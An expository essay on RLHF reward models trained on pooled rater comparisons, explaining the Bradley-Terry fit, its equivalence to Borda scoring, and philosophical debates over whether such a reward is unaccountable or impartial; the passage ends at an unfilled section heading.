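# Is it a fault or a merit that an AI reward model represents no particular person?

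## What does a reward model trained on many people's comparisons learn?

A reward model is a program that takes a request to an AI system and one possible response, and returns a number. A higher number is supposed to mean a better response. Companies use reward models to train chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They build these models from the judgments of many people, called raters or annotators, who repeatedly pick the better of two responses. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

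Raters disagree, sometimes because one of them made a mistake and sometimes because they want different things. The reward model still gives each response one score for everyone, and the resulting ranking may not match any rater's own. Critics consider this a fault because such a reward is accountable to no one. Defenders say that it is impartial, that it finds common ground, or that it has something like the authority of a majority. Judging between these views requires knowing what the score measures when raters disagree, and that question has a fairly exact answer.

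### How comparisons get into an AI system

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the method into three steps. First, developers take a language model, a neural network that has learned to continue text, and train it on sample questions and answers until it responds to requests instead of just continuing the text. Next, they collect comparisons and fit the reward model to them. Finally, the language model responds to a set of prompts, the reward model scores the responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring responses more likely.

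In the last step, developers train the language model to earn a high reward, but subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. They do this because the reward only approximates what people want, and a model pushed too hard towards it tends to get worse. At the theoretical optimum, the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times e^(βr), where r is the reward and β is large when the penalty is weak. When β is large, a small gap between two rewards can shift a great deal of probability from one response to the other, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) point out in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey of work that treats this training as a kind of voting.

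Each record in the comparison data usually contains the prompt, the response the rater chose and the response the rater rejected. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes the usual practice as training one reward model on the aggregate comparisons of many crowdworkers. When the training ignores who made which comparison, the result is a pooled reward model.

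Human comparisons are now one source of reward among several. In the September 2026 edition of his book, Lambert sets RLHF beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether an answer is correct, for example in mathematics. AI systems also supply many of the comparisons. A human comparison costs a dollar or more, and one from a capable AI model costs less than a cent. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, people write a list of principles, a language model picks which of two responses fits a principle better, and developers fit a reward model to those picks as usual. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, and a newer practice scores responses against a checklist written for each prompt. Companies still use human raters, and Lambert reports that they regard their human data as a major technical advantage. His rule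 of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but not very biased, while AI comparisons are the reverse. Written principles don't remove disagreement either. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues observe in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that someone still has to decide who has a say in writing them.

### The Bradley-Terry model and what it assumes

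To turn comparisons into scores, developers need a rule that connects the two. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each response a score r and makes the chance that one response beats another depend only on the difference between their scores:

P(a beats b) = σ(r(a) − r(b)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

If two responses have equal scores, each has an even chance of being preferred. A response that scores 1 point higher than the other has about a 73 percent chance, and one that scores 2 points higher has about an 88 percent chance. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change these chances, so a score of zero has no special meaning.

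Fitting the model means choosing the scores under which the observed comparisons are most probable. In practice the reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number, and training lowers this loss, summed over all comparisons:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)).

A comparison adds about 0.13 to the loss if the chosen response scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, and about 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. Training therefore widens the gaps that agree with the raters and narrows or reverses those that don't. Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on the comparisons, using direct preference optimization, but Lambert notes that this solves the same optimization problem.

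The formula has no term for the rater. Taken literally, it implies that asking a hundred people once gives the same mix of answers as asking one person a hundred times. Conitzer and colleagues describe this as assuming a ground-truth reward that human preferences reflect "up to noise". Halpern and colleagues describe it as treating annotators as interchangeable. The assumption is a sensible simplification when people share a standard, such as that a summary should contain the article's main point or that code should run, and pooling many raters then helps average out their mistakes. But it misdescribes people who have different standards. Suppose 55 percent of raters prefer A to B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A is slightly better by a standard that everyone applies, and the other 45 percent made a mistake. The same figure would also result if 55 percent were certain that A is better and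 45 percent were certain that B is, and no number of single comparisons would distinguish the two cases.

### The theorem: scores follow the Borda count

If the raters disagree and the developer fits the Bradley-Terry model anyway, the scores rank the responses by Borda score under idealized conditions. The Borda score of a response is the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative. The name comes from Jean-Charles de Borda, who proposed an equivalent voting rule in the eighteenth century. Under his rule, each voter ranks the candidates, a candidate earns a point for every rival placed below it, and the candidate with the most points wins.

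The idealized conditions are that the comparisons are unlimited, every pair of responses comes up equally often, and the reward model can give any response any score. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved the result for RLHF. The mathematics is much older. Halpern and colleagues trace its central equation to Zermelo and also find it in Bradley and Terry's work, but those early authors assumed that the comparisons follow the Bradley-Terry model. The modern theorem is useful here because it doesn't need that assumption.

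The proof is short. Fix a prompt with m possible responses, and write p(a, c) for the share of raters who prefer a to c. At the minimum of the loss, its derivative with respect to every score must be zero. Working out the derivative with respect to r(a) gives

Σ [σ(r(a) − r(c)) − p(a, c)] = 0,

where the sum runs over all responses c other than a. Rearranged, this says that the average win rate of a under the fitted scores equals its actual average win rate among the raters, which is its Borda score. Now add to the sum on the fitted side the comparison of a with itself, which contributes σ(0) = ½. Then

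f(r(a)) = (m − 1) × Borda(a) + ½, where f(t) = Σ σ(t − r(c)) over all m responses.

The function f is the same for every response, and it always rises as t rises. A response therefore has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. (If one response won every comparison, no finite score would satisfy the equation. Siththaranjan and colleagues deal with this by adding a small penalty on large scores, and *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) repeats the proof without the penalty.)

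What the fit reproduces is each response's average. It need not reproduce any single comparison, as a small case makes plain.

### An example with two groups of raters

Suppose raters compare three responses, A, B and C, to the same prompt. Fifty-five percent rank A over B over C, and the other 45 percent rank B over C over A. All of them judge carefully, have clear preferences, and would give the same answers tomorrow.

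A wins 55 percent of its comparisons with B and 55 percent with C, so its Borda score, the average of the two, is 0.55. B wins 45 percent against A and 100 percent against C, so its score is 0.725. C wins 45 percent against A and none against B, so its score is 0.225. If A's reward is set at 0, the fitted rewards are about 0.53 for B and −0.99 for C.

| Comparison | Raters who prefer the first | Probability under the fitted rewards |
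|---|---|---|
| A against B | 0.55 | 0.37 |
| A against C | 0.55 | 0.73 |
| B against C | 1.00 | 0.82 |

The fit is wrong in every row of the table, but each response's average is correct. For A, 0.37 and 0.73 average to 0.55. In the first row, a majority prefers A to B, but the fitted rewards put B well ahead.

The pooled ranking is B, A, C, which no rater holds. Following the majority on each pair gives A, B, C, which is the larger group's own ranking. Whether a majority's ranking has a better claim to decide is a separate question. B comes first in the pooled ranking because nobody puts it last. Borda scoring tends to favour such options, which some people consider a merit.

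Training then amplifies the result. If the language model starts out equally likely to give any of the three responses, and β is 1, it ends up giving B about 55 percent of the time, A 33 percent and C 12 percent. With β at 5, it gives B about 93 percent of the time and C hardly ever, so users see almost no sign of the difference between the groups.

Reward models are usually tested by how often they agree with raters on comparisons held back from training. This score alone also cannot show how much of the remaining disagreement is error and how much is conviction. Lambert and colleagues cite agreement of roughly 60 to 75 percent in published work. In the example, the pooled ranking agrees with 67 percent of comparisons, and no single ranking could agree with more than 70 percent. Raters who never make a mistake could therefore produce a score in the published range.

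### Where the theorem stops applying

Real training meets none of the idealized conditions, and uneven sampling is the easiest departure to analyse. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (2026), a paper on public leaderboards that rank AI models by votes, warns that Bradley-Terry and Borda rankings may not match when some pairs meet more often than others. Halpern and colleagues prove a version of the match that allows some responses to turn up more often, provided that the Borda score weights wins by how often each opposing response was drawn. In the example, B owes its lead to its perfect record against C, so the lead shrinks as C becomes rarer. Once C makes up less than a tenth of the responses drawn for comparison, A overtakes B, even though no rater has changed their mind. The order of A and B therefore depends on how often the developer's software happened to produce a third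 response.

A second departure from Borda scoring is that a real reward model cannot set each score independently, because the same network parameters produce all of them. It is also trained on only a sparse sample of comparisons. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem by Ge and coauthors about reward models that compute the score as a weighted sum of fixed features of the response. In some cases, such a model scores one response below another even though every rater prefers the first, which Borda scoring never does. The theorem shows only that such cases exist, not how often they occur in practice.

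Developers can also change the voting rule without meaning to. Many projects collect several judgments on each pair and keep only the majority's choice, treating the minority's votes as noise. Halpern and colleagues note that fitting Bradley-Terry to data cleaned in this way ranks responses by how many majority contests they win, which is a different voting rule, named after Copeland. In the example, the cleaning changes the ranking from B, A, C to A, B, C. Voting theorists would expect that rules can disagree like this. Conitzer and colleagues, for example, give a set of 23 voters' rankings that produces three different orders under three well-known rules.

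Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that Borda scoring can also give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. If the larger group in the example claimed to rank C above B, the scores would become 0.55 for A, 0.50 for C and 0.45 for B, and the group's favourite, A, would win. This requires coordination and some knowledge of how the others will vote. Ordinary paid raters probably lack both, but an organized group might have them.

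### Hidden context

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for any information that affects a comparison but is not an input to the reward model. It includes the rater's identity, circumstances that the rater can see but the model isn't given (the paper's instance is the day of the week), the criterion the rater was applying, and the passing lapses and moods that make a person inconsistent. In the example, the hidden context is the rater's group. If the model had received the group as an input, the same method would have recovered two correct rankings. Without that input, the method has to merge them in the way the theorem describes.

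Hidden context does no harm if it acts like the same kind of random noise on every response. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that in this case, which the Bradley-Terry model was made for, the fitted scores rank responses by their average value to the raters. The ranking can be wrong when the hidden context matters much more for some responses than for others. Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary chatbot that advises American high school students on college admissions. Its developer asks customers whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, a federal grant for students from poor families. Most customers are well off and would slightly prefer to read about something else. The poorer students need the information badly, but a comparison records only which response a person prefers, not how much it matters to them. The reward for mentioning the grant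 falls, and the chatbot stops mentioning it. More data of this kind would not help, since they also prove that no method that uses only such comparisons can always recover the order of average values.

They checked the theory on an artificial problem in which the alternatives are numbers between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone values a number at its own size. From 0.8 upwards, a number is worth either double its size or nothing, depending on a hidden coin toss. The average value therefore rises steadily to 1. The Borda score rises to about 0.9 and then drops to about a half where the coin toss comes in, because an alternative that is worthless half the time loses about half its comparisons, however good it is otherwise. The reward they fitted to simulated comparisons closely tracked the Borda score rather than the average.

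Siththaranjan and colleagues also ran an experiment on real data, a set of comparisons released by Anthropic in which some raters chose the more helpful response and others the less harmful one. They trained one ordinary reward model on each half and a third on both together, without labels showing which instruction each rater had followed. They then tested all three on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving dangerous answers, and counted how often each model scored the dangerous answer above a safe one. The model trained on helpfulness did so 52.4 percent of the time, the model trained on harmlessness 3.7 percent, and the pooled model 25.1 percent, a level of caution that neither group of raters had asked for. The paper proposes a distributional reward model, which returns a spread of scores instead of one number so that such conflicts show up. In this case the developer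 could also have kept the two halves apart, because the dataset labels them, but disagreements between raters following the same instructions have no such label.

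## What is the complaint that a pooled reward answers to no one?

Pooling can produce a ranking that no rater holds, as it did with responses A, B and C. Some critics object that such a reward answers to no one. The phrase covers at least three complaints, which rest on different premises, so a good reply to one may not answer the others.

| Complaint | Premises | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Grounding | A reward learned from one person's choices has authority because it reflects what that person wants. A pooled reward reflects what no person wants. A reward has no other source of authority. | A pooled reward has no authority. |
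| Service | An AI system serves people well only if its reward fits what they want. A pooled reward fits an average user. Few real people, perhaps none, want what the average user wants. | A pooled reward serves few people well, perhaps none. |
| Accountability | Someone should be able to justify the reward to the people it affects, and to revise it. Nobody can do this for a pooled reward. | A pooled reward is unaccountable. |

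If the head of an AI company made every comparison personally, the reward would reflect that person's desires and everyone would know whom to ask about it, but it might suit hardly anybody else. A company could also give every user a private reward model that fitted them perfectly but refuse to tell anyone how it worked, which would leave users with nobody to question.

### Whose desires does the reward express?

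RLHF began as a method for learning from one person, but Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that developers now almost always apply it to comparisons from many people. With one person, the reward seems to get its authority from that person. Their comparisons show what they want, and the system pursues it on their behalf, although even one person's comparisons may not express desires. This account doesn't work for a reward pooled from forty raters, because there is no single person whose desires it represents.

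Lambert and colleagues find the same difficulty in the history of the method. Engineers first used reward functions for goals with a definite best outcome, such as completing a task with as little energy as possible. Reward functions fit less well when developers reduce many people's desires to a single function. Lambert and colleagues list the belief that one model can represent many users among the "presumptions" of RLHF, by which they mean habits of practice that, unlike assumptions, have no academic literature behind them.

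So developers adopted pooling without a worked-out justification. But the grounding complaint depends on a stronger claim, that a ranking no individual holds represents nobody's values, and ordinary institutions give some reason to doubt that.

After months of amendments, a legislature might pass a budget that every member partly dislikes and perhaps none would have written. People would still call it the legislature's budget, because a majority voted for the final text and the members can amend it next year. Raters compare pairs of responses, but they neither vote on the resulting ranking nor amend it.

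A jury's verdict gets its authority instead from being evidence of what happened. Suppose twelve jurors convict someone, some because they believe an eyewitness and others because of the fingerprints. The verdict stands even though no single line of reasoning persuaded them all. It would be odd to ask whose desire it expresses, because it is their joint judgment about what happened. Raters who judge whether an answer about medicine is accurate are in a similar position.

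If the average family has 1.9 children, every family affects that figure, but no family has 1.9 children and none has endorsed the figure. A pooled score is rather like this, because every comparison used to train the reward model affects the score but nobody has approved it.

The fact that no individual holds the pooled ranking therefore doesn't mean that it represents nobody's values. In the A, B and C example, the pooled ranking agrees with every rater on two of the three pairs, while the majority's ranking would agree with the smaller group on fewer. But the comparison with an average also counts against the defenders of pooling, because the mere fact that a score depends on everyone's answers doesn't give anyone a reason to accept it.

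### Groups with attitudes of their own

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit make the bolder claim that a group can have beliefs and goals of its own, which may differ from those of its members. Much of their argument starts from the discursive dilemma, a puzzle that legal scholars first noticed in courts with several judges.

The same puzzle can arise among raters. Suppose three of them agree that a chatbot should refuse a request exactly when the answer could help someone do serious harm and is hard to find elsewhere. They disagree about whether a particular request meets these two conditions.

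| | Could it help someone do serious harm? | Is it hard to find elsewhere? | Should the chatbot refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Rater 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Rater 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but the majority accepts the rule, accepts that the request meets both conditions, and rejects the conclusion that follows. List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem isn't limited to majority voting. No voting rule can always give complete and consistent answers to questions connected like these if it must work for whatever consistent opinions people hold, count everyone equally, and settle every question in the same way from people's opinions on that question alone.

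A group that wants consistent views must let its answer to one question depend on what its members think about other questions. It could vote on the two conditions and derive the conclusion from the results. The three raters would then decide as a group that the chatbot should refuse, although two of them individually think it should answer. With a third condition, the group can even disagree with all of its members. Suppose the chatbot should refuse only if the user has also given no good reason for asking, and each rater rejects a different condition. Each condition then has a two-to-one majority, so the group decides that the chatbot should refuse, while every rater individually thinks it should answer.

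On List and Pettit's account, a view that no member holds can still be a real attitude of the group, provided that the group can form consistent views, act on them, and correct them when they clash.

Raters probably don't form a group of this kind. A pooled reward model does give a consistent ranking, since numerical scores can't put A above B, B above C and C above A. But the raters may never meet, they don't see the combined result, and they usually give no reasons for their choices. If the fitted scores conflict with what most raters believe about harm, the raters have no occasion to notice the conflict and no procedure for correcting it. List and Pettit's theory therefore removes an objection to pooled rewards without showing that the raters collectively want what the reward model scores highly.

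An AI company is much more plausibly a group with attitudes than its raters are. List and Pettit think people can hold a group responsible if it faces a morally significant choice, can judge the reasons on each side, and controls what it does. A company that decides how to build a reward model plausibly meets all three conditions, whether or not its raters do.

### Are preferences the right thing to combine?

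Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to pooling for a different reason. They argue that people's combined preferences are the wrong target for an AI system, even if someone found a perfect way to combine them.

The usual theoretical defence of that target is a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. Suppose that every person and the AI system choose consistently in the sense of expected utility theory, that people share the same beliefs about what is likely, and that the system prefers whatever everybody prefers. Then the system must rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. A pooled reward generally isn't such a sum, because a comparison doesn't record how much the rater cares, so the theorem wouldn't justify current practice even if all its assumptions held. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also doubt the assumptions. A single person may find two options impossible to compare, and weighing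 one person's gain against another's loss takes a moral argument that utility theory doesn't supply.

Their objection about the data applies more directly to reward models. A rater comparing two responses may be judging which they would enjoy more, which they think is best all things considered, or which better meets a standard such as harmlessness. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues call the last of these a "goodness-of-a-kind" judgment, and they think RLHF raters typically make this kind.

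Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a chatbot that can generate copyrighted short stories. Most say yes. Counting the answers equally makes sense if a developer wants to know what people would enjoy. It is a poor way to decide whether the chatbot should generate the stories, because copyright holders also have a claim, and the paper suggests that they might deserve a veto. Equal counting can also fail for judgments of harm. If most raters don't recognise antisemitic tropes, a reward that counts all raters equally won't penalise them. A developer might give more weight to the people whom the harm would affect, partly because they tend to know more about it.

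This objection weakens the grounding complaint as much as pooling, because both depend on the assumption that a reward gets its authority from desires. If the raters are applying a standard, a reward that matches nobody's desires can still be well founded, as long as it follows the right standard.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also argue against building a single powerful system to optimise the preferences of all humanity. They argue that the calculation would be intractable, that no realistic developer has an incentive to build such a system impartially, and that it would put immense power in a few hands. These arguments are weaker against a reward model for one company's chatbot.

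Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose replacing combined preferences with standards that the affected people negotiate for each kind of system. A self-driving car would follow the rules of the road, and an assistant would help its user without harming others. The view is contractualist, meaning that a standard's authority comes from fair agreement. Because people often can't reach actual agreement, the proposal also allows standards that they would hypothetically have accepted. Somebody then has to decide what people would have accepted, and that decision needs as much defence as the choice of a voting rule. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues recognize part of this problem and call for democratic bodies with legitimate authority over AI systems.

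### The average user

Gârbacea (2026) makes the service complaint in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, a position paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. She argues that pooled training optimises for an "average user" who "may not actually exist". Developers collect comparisons from perhaps a few thousand people and release the resulting model to billions. She calls the outcome "preference mediocrity", a reward that is less than ideal for nearly everyone, and compares it to making shoes in one size.

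One of her examples supports a somewhat different conclusion. Suppose 60 percent of annotators prefer direct answers and 40 percent prefer answers with careful caveats. If these are the only two options, the fitted scores differ by about 0.41. A language model that starts out equally likely to give either answer then gives the direct one 60 percent of the time when β is 1, and 88 percent of the time when a weaker penalty for drift raises β to 5. Strong training thus gives a majority of real people nearly what they want, and the remaining complaint is about the other 40 percent.

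A pooled reward comes to represent the imaginary user when there are many such questions. Gârbacea notes that someone may be in the minority on formality, level of detail and style at once. If five unrelated questions each split users 60 to 40, only about 8 percent of users are in the majority on all five (0.6⁵ ≈ 0.078). With ten questions, fewer than 1 percent are. Real tastes are often related, which would raise these figures, but a reward that follows the majority on every question may still match very few people completely.

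How much this matters depends on how people value an answer that is close to what they want. A shoe two sizes too small is useless, but an explanation with slightly too much detail may serve both an expert and a beginner tolerably well. Gârbacea's analogy holds only if most differences between people are like differences in shoe size. That seems true of a doctor and a patient who ask about the same diagnosis, but much less true of people who disagree about bullet points.

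Users can also say what they want, and asking for caveats changes which response should be preferred. The pooled reward influences the system most when the user hasn't specified anything. Gârbacea replies that people shouldn't have to keep rewriting their prompts to get ordinary good service. When others say that current chatbots satisfy most users, she answers that those users have nothing to compare the chatbots with, and that overall satisfaction can hide a badly served minority. She cites research in which models predicted the majority's judgments well but systematically mispredicted those of minority annotators.

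Separate rewards would directly address the service complaint, but they could make the accountability complaint worse, because auditors would have to check billions of systems that behave differently instead of one. Gârbacea proposes personalising matters such as style while keeping rules on accuracy and safety the same for everyone, but someone would have to be accountable for where that boundary is drawn.

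### What job do the raters have?

Whether anyone can answer for a pooled reward depends on the raters' role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles that developers tend to mix up.

Raters in the role Coyne calls extension apply the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide. They should answer as the designers would, and the designers may overrule them freely. Raters who serve as evidence give the designers a reason to believe something about a fact, such as whether an answer is true, or about what a community thinks, such as whether it finds a joke offensive. A designer who ignored good evidence would be irrational. Raters with authority give the designers a reason to act simply by deciding, as a legislature does, even if the designers believe the decision is mistaken.

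The roles call for different procedures.

| Decision | Extension | Evidence | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing raters | People likely to judge as the designers would | People with relevant knowledge for facts; usually a representative sample for community views | A random or representative sample of the population |
| Instructing them | Ask which response best fits company policy | Ask whether a claim is true, or whether most people would find it offensive | Ask whether the system should be able to give the response |
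| Checking their work | Compare it with the designers' own answers, or raters with one another | Compare raters with one another for facts, but not for community views | Use neither test |
| Combining answers | A yes or no for each case is often enough | A yes or no may do for facts; keep percentages for community views | Depends on what is fair, with majority rule as a starting point |

The conflict is clearest when a company checks its raters' judgments. Agreement among raters is a good sign if the company wants them to follow its policy or spot factual errors. But if it wants to know how the public divides, agreement may only mean that the raters are too much alike. Keeping only the majority's choice on each pair would also hide the division.

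Evidence and authority are compatible. People have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because of how courts select jurors, an idea Coyne takes from the philosopher David Estlund. Extension conflicts with authority, because a company that selects raters for agreeing with its designers removes the independence that authority requires. Coyne thinks that a lone rater has no authority, and that a group could have it only if it were representative and the company agreed to accept its decisions. Whether any real group of raters meets those conditions is a separate question.

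The designers' responsibility depends on the raters' role. If the raters extend the designers' judgment, the designers are responsible for everything. If the raters provide evidence, the designers can defend themselves by showing that they had good reason to trust it. The designers can say that overruling the raters would have been wrong only if the raters have authority.

### The case of InstructGPT

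InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT that OpenAI trained with RLHF, is a historical example of extension. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) were unusually frank in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* about whose preferences they had used. Besides the raters' preferences, they wrote, "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers designing this study".

The researchers hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast Asia, through the freelance site Upwork and the data company Scale AI. They wrote the instructions and answered questions about difficult cases in a shared chat room. In choosing contractors, they favored candidates who agreed with them. They compared the candidates' flags on sensitive texts and rankings of responses with their own, and graded the candidates' written replies to sensitive prompts. Coyne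 reports that candidates who agreed with the researchers less than 75 percent of the time faced a "soft" rejection.

In this case the grounding complaint has an answer. The researchers wanted the pooled reward to reproduce their judgment, and it succeeded or failed by that standard, regardless of each contractor's own ranking. They also published their names and described what they did, which partly answers the accountability complaint.

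The copy was probably far from exact. The contractors agreed with one another only about 73 percent of the time, so they can't all have been reproducing the same judgments. To save money, Ouyang and colleagues usually had one contractor label each comparison, and they admit that repeated labels could have helped them find where the contractors disagreed. Coyne also criticizes the instructions, which told contractors to make sure that responses were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". A contractor could take this to mean the company's standard, the community's or their own. The reward therefore probably blended the researchers' judgments with the contractors' own, in unknown proportions.

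Ouyang and colleagues didn't claim that they, the contractors or OpenAI's customers were the right people to consult. The customers supplied most of the prompts and came from a waiting list that had started with OpenAI's employees. In its announcement, OpenAI also warned that the method didn't guarantee alignment with the preferences of any broader group. The project dates from 2022, and its figures may not describe how OpenAI works now.

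Anthropic took a different approach in a 2022 project that Coyne classes as evidence. Its researchers let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit, and didn't filter the workers by agreement. But they also ran a chat channel for discussing hard cases, and Coyne thinks this diluted the workers' judgment with the researchers' own, perhaps unavoidably.

### Shifting the responsibility

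Mixed procedures like these can also mislead people about who is responsible. A company might select raters who agree with its staff, correct them when they disagree, and then present the result as the judgment of independent experts or the public. If the chatbot harms somebody, the company can blame the raters, although it made the important decisions itself. Coyne calls this "responsibility laundering", adapting a term from Rubel, Castro and Pham.

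Someone is responsible for a pooled reward and benefits from the impression that no one is. The accountability complaint is right that there is a problem, but wrong that no one is responsible. Pooling makes that impression easier to create, because nobody can reasonably ask a rater to defend a ranking the rater never held. The remedy is to find out who chose the raters, wrote their instructions and decided how to combine their answers.

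Coyne sees some merit in leaving all the responsibility with the developers, since then at least someone is responsible for the harm. The drawback is that a few unelected people impose their own judgment on everyone else. Coyne would avoid having to choose once and for all by splitting annotation into separate dimensions, each with its own raters and instructions:

- For tone, the company can use raters to extend its own taste, because there is no correct answer and the company has a right to its own style.
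- For the dosage of a medicine, it needs evidence about a fact.
- For whether to reproduce offensive words from popular songs, it needs evidence about what the community thinks.
- For whether a chatbot should say who won the 2020 US election or decline to discuss it, Coyne recommends authority. The question has a true answer, but a refusal to give it raises a question of democratic legitimacy.

The split has to be finer than the labels companies use now. "Helpfulness", for example, covers correctness, coherence, complexity and length, which may call for different raters. Running several procedures also takes more computing power, as Coyne concedes. Conflicts between the dimensions are a harder problem. A company that consults experts about accuracy and the public about politics still has to decide how much each counts in the final reward. Coyne replies that any single reward already contains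 such weights, and that designers, evidence or a representative group could settle them too. This doesn't solve the problem, because someone must still choose who sets the weights, but it does oblige the company to say who set them.

### Published specifications

A published specification such as OpenAI's Model Spec might seem to supply the author that a pooled reward lacks. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls the spec "a transparency and accountability tool". A public standard lets people tell whether a strange response is a mistake or intended behaviour, and gives them something definite to criticise. The Model Spec is also relevant to the service complaint, because many of its rules on tone, depth and format are defaults that users can change.

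The Model Spec has no single author. Anyone at OpenAI can propose a change, dozens of people have contributed text, and "a broad set of cross-functional stakeholders" approves the final version. OpenAI has collected views from over 1,000 people worldwide and revised the document after internal review. In Coyne's terms, the people it consulted supplied evidence but had no authority, because OpenAI decided which of their views to adopt.

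Anthropic's constitution, the corresponding document for its Claude models, credits individual writers, including the philosopher Amanda Askell, which helps readers who want to know whose reasoning they are examining. But Anthropic decides how to train Claude, so it has to answer for the result, as OpenAI does for ChatGPT. Statutes often have no identifiable author, but citizens can still vote out the legislators who passed them. People who object to a specification can send comments or use another product, but they have no comparable way to make the company change it.

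A published specification also doesn't show exactly what the reward model favours. OpenAI says that its production models don't yet fully follow the Model Spec, and it has released tests to measure the gap, but these examine the finished model, not the reward model. Lambert and colleagues observe that outsiders can look for flaws in a chatbot even when its workings are secret, but can't do the same with a private reward model, which the company may reuse to train its next chatbot. A user who gets a strange answer can check it against a published rule, but can't find out whether the reward model favoured that answer or whose comparisons led it to do so.

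## Does belonging to nobody make a reward impartial?

Defenders of pooling can answer that the critics are objecting to impartiality, since a fair reward ought to match nobody's preferences exactly. When two sisters ask an aunt to divide their late parents' furniture, a fair division will probably match neither sister's wish list, and one that matched either list exactly would look suspicious. Likewise, a reward that reproduced one rater's ranking would favour that rater's tastes and interests. On this view, a pooled reward has no owner to favour. Every comparison enters the training loss on the same terms, whoever made it, and nobody has to decide whose opinion matters most.

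John Harsanyi gave the most exact account of impartial judgment, which he described as a sum over everybody's good. If the defenders rely on this account, their argument works only if such a sum is impartial and a pooled reward is such a sum.

### Anonymity

Voting theorists call a rule anonymous if swapping two people's preferences leaves the result unchanged. A pooled reward model comes close, because developers fit it without recording who made which comparison. It is strictly anonymous only if the raters judge the same number of pairs, since someone who judges a thousand has about ten times the influence of someone who judges a hundred.

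Anonymity is a weak requirement. A rule that always picked response A, regardless of what raters preferred, would be anonymous, and so would a rule that picked the response most raters hated. If a city's landlords vote on rent control with equal votes, the procedure is also anonymous, but few tenants would call it impartial, since they have no vote.

An impartial decision gives due weight to the interests of everyone it affects, and gives nobody extra weight for being who they are. Sometimes that means treating people differently, as when a judge who owns shares in one of the companies in a lawsuit has to stand aside. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that developers give more weight to the people whom a response would harm. This breaks anonymity, but it may well be more impartial than counting everyone equally.

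### Smith's spectator and Harsanyi's sum

Adam Smith observed in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) that a man who expected to lose his little finger tomorrow wouldn't sleep tonight, but would snore soundly after hearing that an earthquake had swallowed China. Yet he would never claim that his finger mattered more. Smith explained that people correct their feelings by imagining how an impartial spectator would see them. The spectator knows the facts, has no stake in the outcome, and can enter into the feelings of everyone concerned.

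The spectator is nobody in particular, which supports the case for pooling. But the spectator's authority also rests on knowledge and sympathy, so the spectator can disagree with everyone if everyone is prejudiced. A reward model fitted to raters' choices lacks this independence and will tend to reproduce any prejudice the raters all share.

Smith's spectator doesn't add anything up. Harsanyi introduced the addition in two arguments that he published in the 1950s. One of them, the impartial observer argument, asks you to choose between two policies without knowing who you are. You have an equal chance of being any of the n people affected, and you would have that person's tastes as well as their circumstances. If you follow expected utility theory, which tells you to weigh each possible outcome by its probability, each life counts for 1/n and you rank the policies by

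W = (u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ) / n,

where u₁ is how good the policy is for the first person, and so on. This is utilitarian welfare. The argument needs the equal chances, the theory of choice, and some way of comparing how good life is for one person with how good it is for another.

Harsanyi's aggregation theorem doesn't need the imaginary chooser. It assumes that each person and whoever decides for the group follow expected utility theory, and that the decision-maker is indifferent between two risky prospects whenever everyone in the group is. It follows that the decision-maker must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt the theorem's assumptions.

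In outline, the proof represents each prospect by the list of utilities it gives to each person. If two prospects have the same list, everybody is indifferent between them, so the decision-maker must value them equally. The value of a prospect therefore depends only on its list. If a coin toss decides between two prospects, then under expected utility theory each person's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the two prospects, and the decision-maker's value is halfway too. For any other odds, the utilities and the value are averages weighted by those odds. Only a weighted sum of the utilities, plus a constant, has this property.

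Equal weights require a judgment that the theorem doesn't supply, about how to put different people's utilities on one scale. Once that judgment is made, anonymity implies that everyone counts the same. Amartya Sen and John Weymark raised the deeper doubt that the theorem's utilities are numbers describing how people choose under risk, and the theorem doesn't prove that they measure how well off anyone is.

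### The separateness of persons

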